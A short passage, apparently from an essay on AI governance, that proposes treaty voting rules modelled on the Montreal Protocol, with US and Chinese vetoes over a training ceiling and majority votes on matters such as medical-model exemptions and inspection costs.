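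Giving those governments seats on the council would help, but because the council decides by consensus, each new seat would add another veto. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, if members can't reach consensus on tightening controls on a chemical already covered, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. An AI treaty could reserve vetoes over the training ceiling for the United States and China, and let all members vote on other questions, such as which medical models to exempt and how to share the cost of inspections.
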